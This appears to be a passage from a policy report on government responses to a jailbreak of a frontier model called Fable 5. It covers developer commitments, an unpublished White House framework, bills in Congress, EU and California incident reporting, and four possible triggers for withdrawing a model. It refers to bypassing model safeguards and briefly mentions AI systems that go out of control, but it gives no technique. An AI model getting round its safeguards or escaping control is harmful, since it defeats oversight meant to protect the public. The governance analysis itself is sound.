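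- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps decide which to patch first (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, while a jailbreak is a flaw in a model's safeguards. If Fable 5 found a vulnerability in a bank's systems, the clearinghouse could help get it patched. The law firm's description of the clearinghouse's role doesn't include judging the prompt that made Fable 5 look for the vulnerability.

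Agencies had 30 to 60 days for most of this work, so they had barely begun when Amazon's report arrived.

On 30 June, Anthropic made commitments that go further. It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, and will assign staff to work alongside the testers. When it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will quickly notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised computing power for government research and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard.

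"Significant" and "quickly" leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. Tying the promise to a severity scale could make it more precise. For example, it could require notice within 24 hours of any jailbreak rated CJS-2 or above.

Some of Anthropic's promises were conditions of lifting the restrictions. The department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

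### The framework nobody has published

In late June, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune that Anthropic and the government were working on a policy framework for similar situations in future. The executive order separately required a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. A White House official told Semafor that this second framework was finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed companies on it.

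The White House would not disclose what its AI framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The text was still unreleased in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right called for its details, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

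A government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them what worries the government. It has much less reason to hide its threshold for action. Developers cannot plan around a threshold they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

### Proposals for a formal process

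Anthropic and Rasser both want Congress to settle this by law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers and protection against capture by the industry.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills before Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into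 force. Until then, officials could stop a model without most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

Representative Ted Lieu cited the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in support of a separate "kill switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). The bill mainly targets AI systems that go out of control, whereas a jailbroken model does what its user wants.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a common hazard scale for AI models, based on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal agencies would set the levels within six months and decide which safeguards each one requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check those safeguards. The document names no author or issuing body, but its complaint that AI has "no referee" suggests that it came from outside the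 administration.

This scale would rate models, while Anthropic's rates jailbreaks. The two could work together, because a moderate jailbreak of a very hazardous model may deserve a faster response than a serious jailbreak of a weak one. The proposal does not specify what should happen when someone gets past a required safeguard in one narrow respect.

### Reporting rules in Europe and California

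The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve injury, death or a loss of control over the model.

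Amazon's finding would probably not have qualified under either law, because nobody has reported any harm from it. Both laws deal with reporting and do not specify when a model should be withdrawn.

Companies have begun to add such duties to their own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on the EU code and SB 53 to write a sample framework that any developer can adapt. It warns, however, that the sample does not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

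### Four possible triggers

A government could act on any bypass, on a severity rating, on a universal jailbreak, or only on evidence that attackers are using the technique. These thresholds would have led to very different decisions in June 2026.

| Trigger | Result in June 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any bypass | Withdraw Fable 5, and other leading models with known jailbreaks | Bars almost every release |
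| A severity level, such as CJS-3 | No withdrawal, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right | Somebody has to make the comparison, and the developer has an interest in the result |
| A universal jailbreak | No action, since nobody had found one | Ignores a narrow technique that exposes one catastrophic flaw |
| Evidence of real misuse | No action on the public evidence | May come only after the damage |

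A severity level seems the best of the four, because only it depends on what the jailbreak adds to attackers' abilities. It would have been hard to use on 12 June, since Anthropic had not yet published its scale and the government had no public comparison of its own. Officials could have assumed the jailbreak was severe for a few days while CAISI tested several other models on the same code, then ended the restrictions if those models matched Fable 5's results.

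The other triggers could still be used. A universal jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos 5, or evidence of serious attacks, would justify restrictions before anyone had finished scoring the jailbreak. A minor bypass could lead to a notice to the government and a repair deadline.

The response could also have been milder than a shutdown. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have temporarily sent all requests related to software security there too. This would have inconvenienced programmers and might have missed requests that looked like routine debugging, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work.

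Officials could also have asked Anthropic to search its stored traffic for earlier uses of the technique. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but neither of its June posts gives the results of such a search. A search might have missed some uses, because the requests looked much like ordinary defensive work. The model had been public for only three days, though, so there was little traffic to check.
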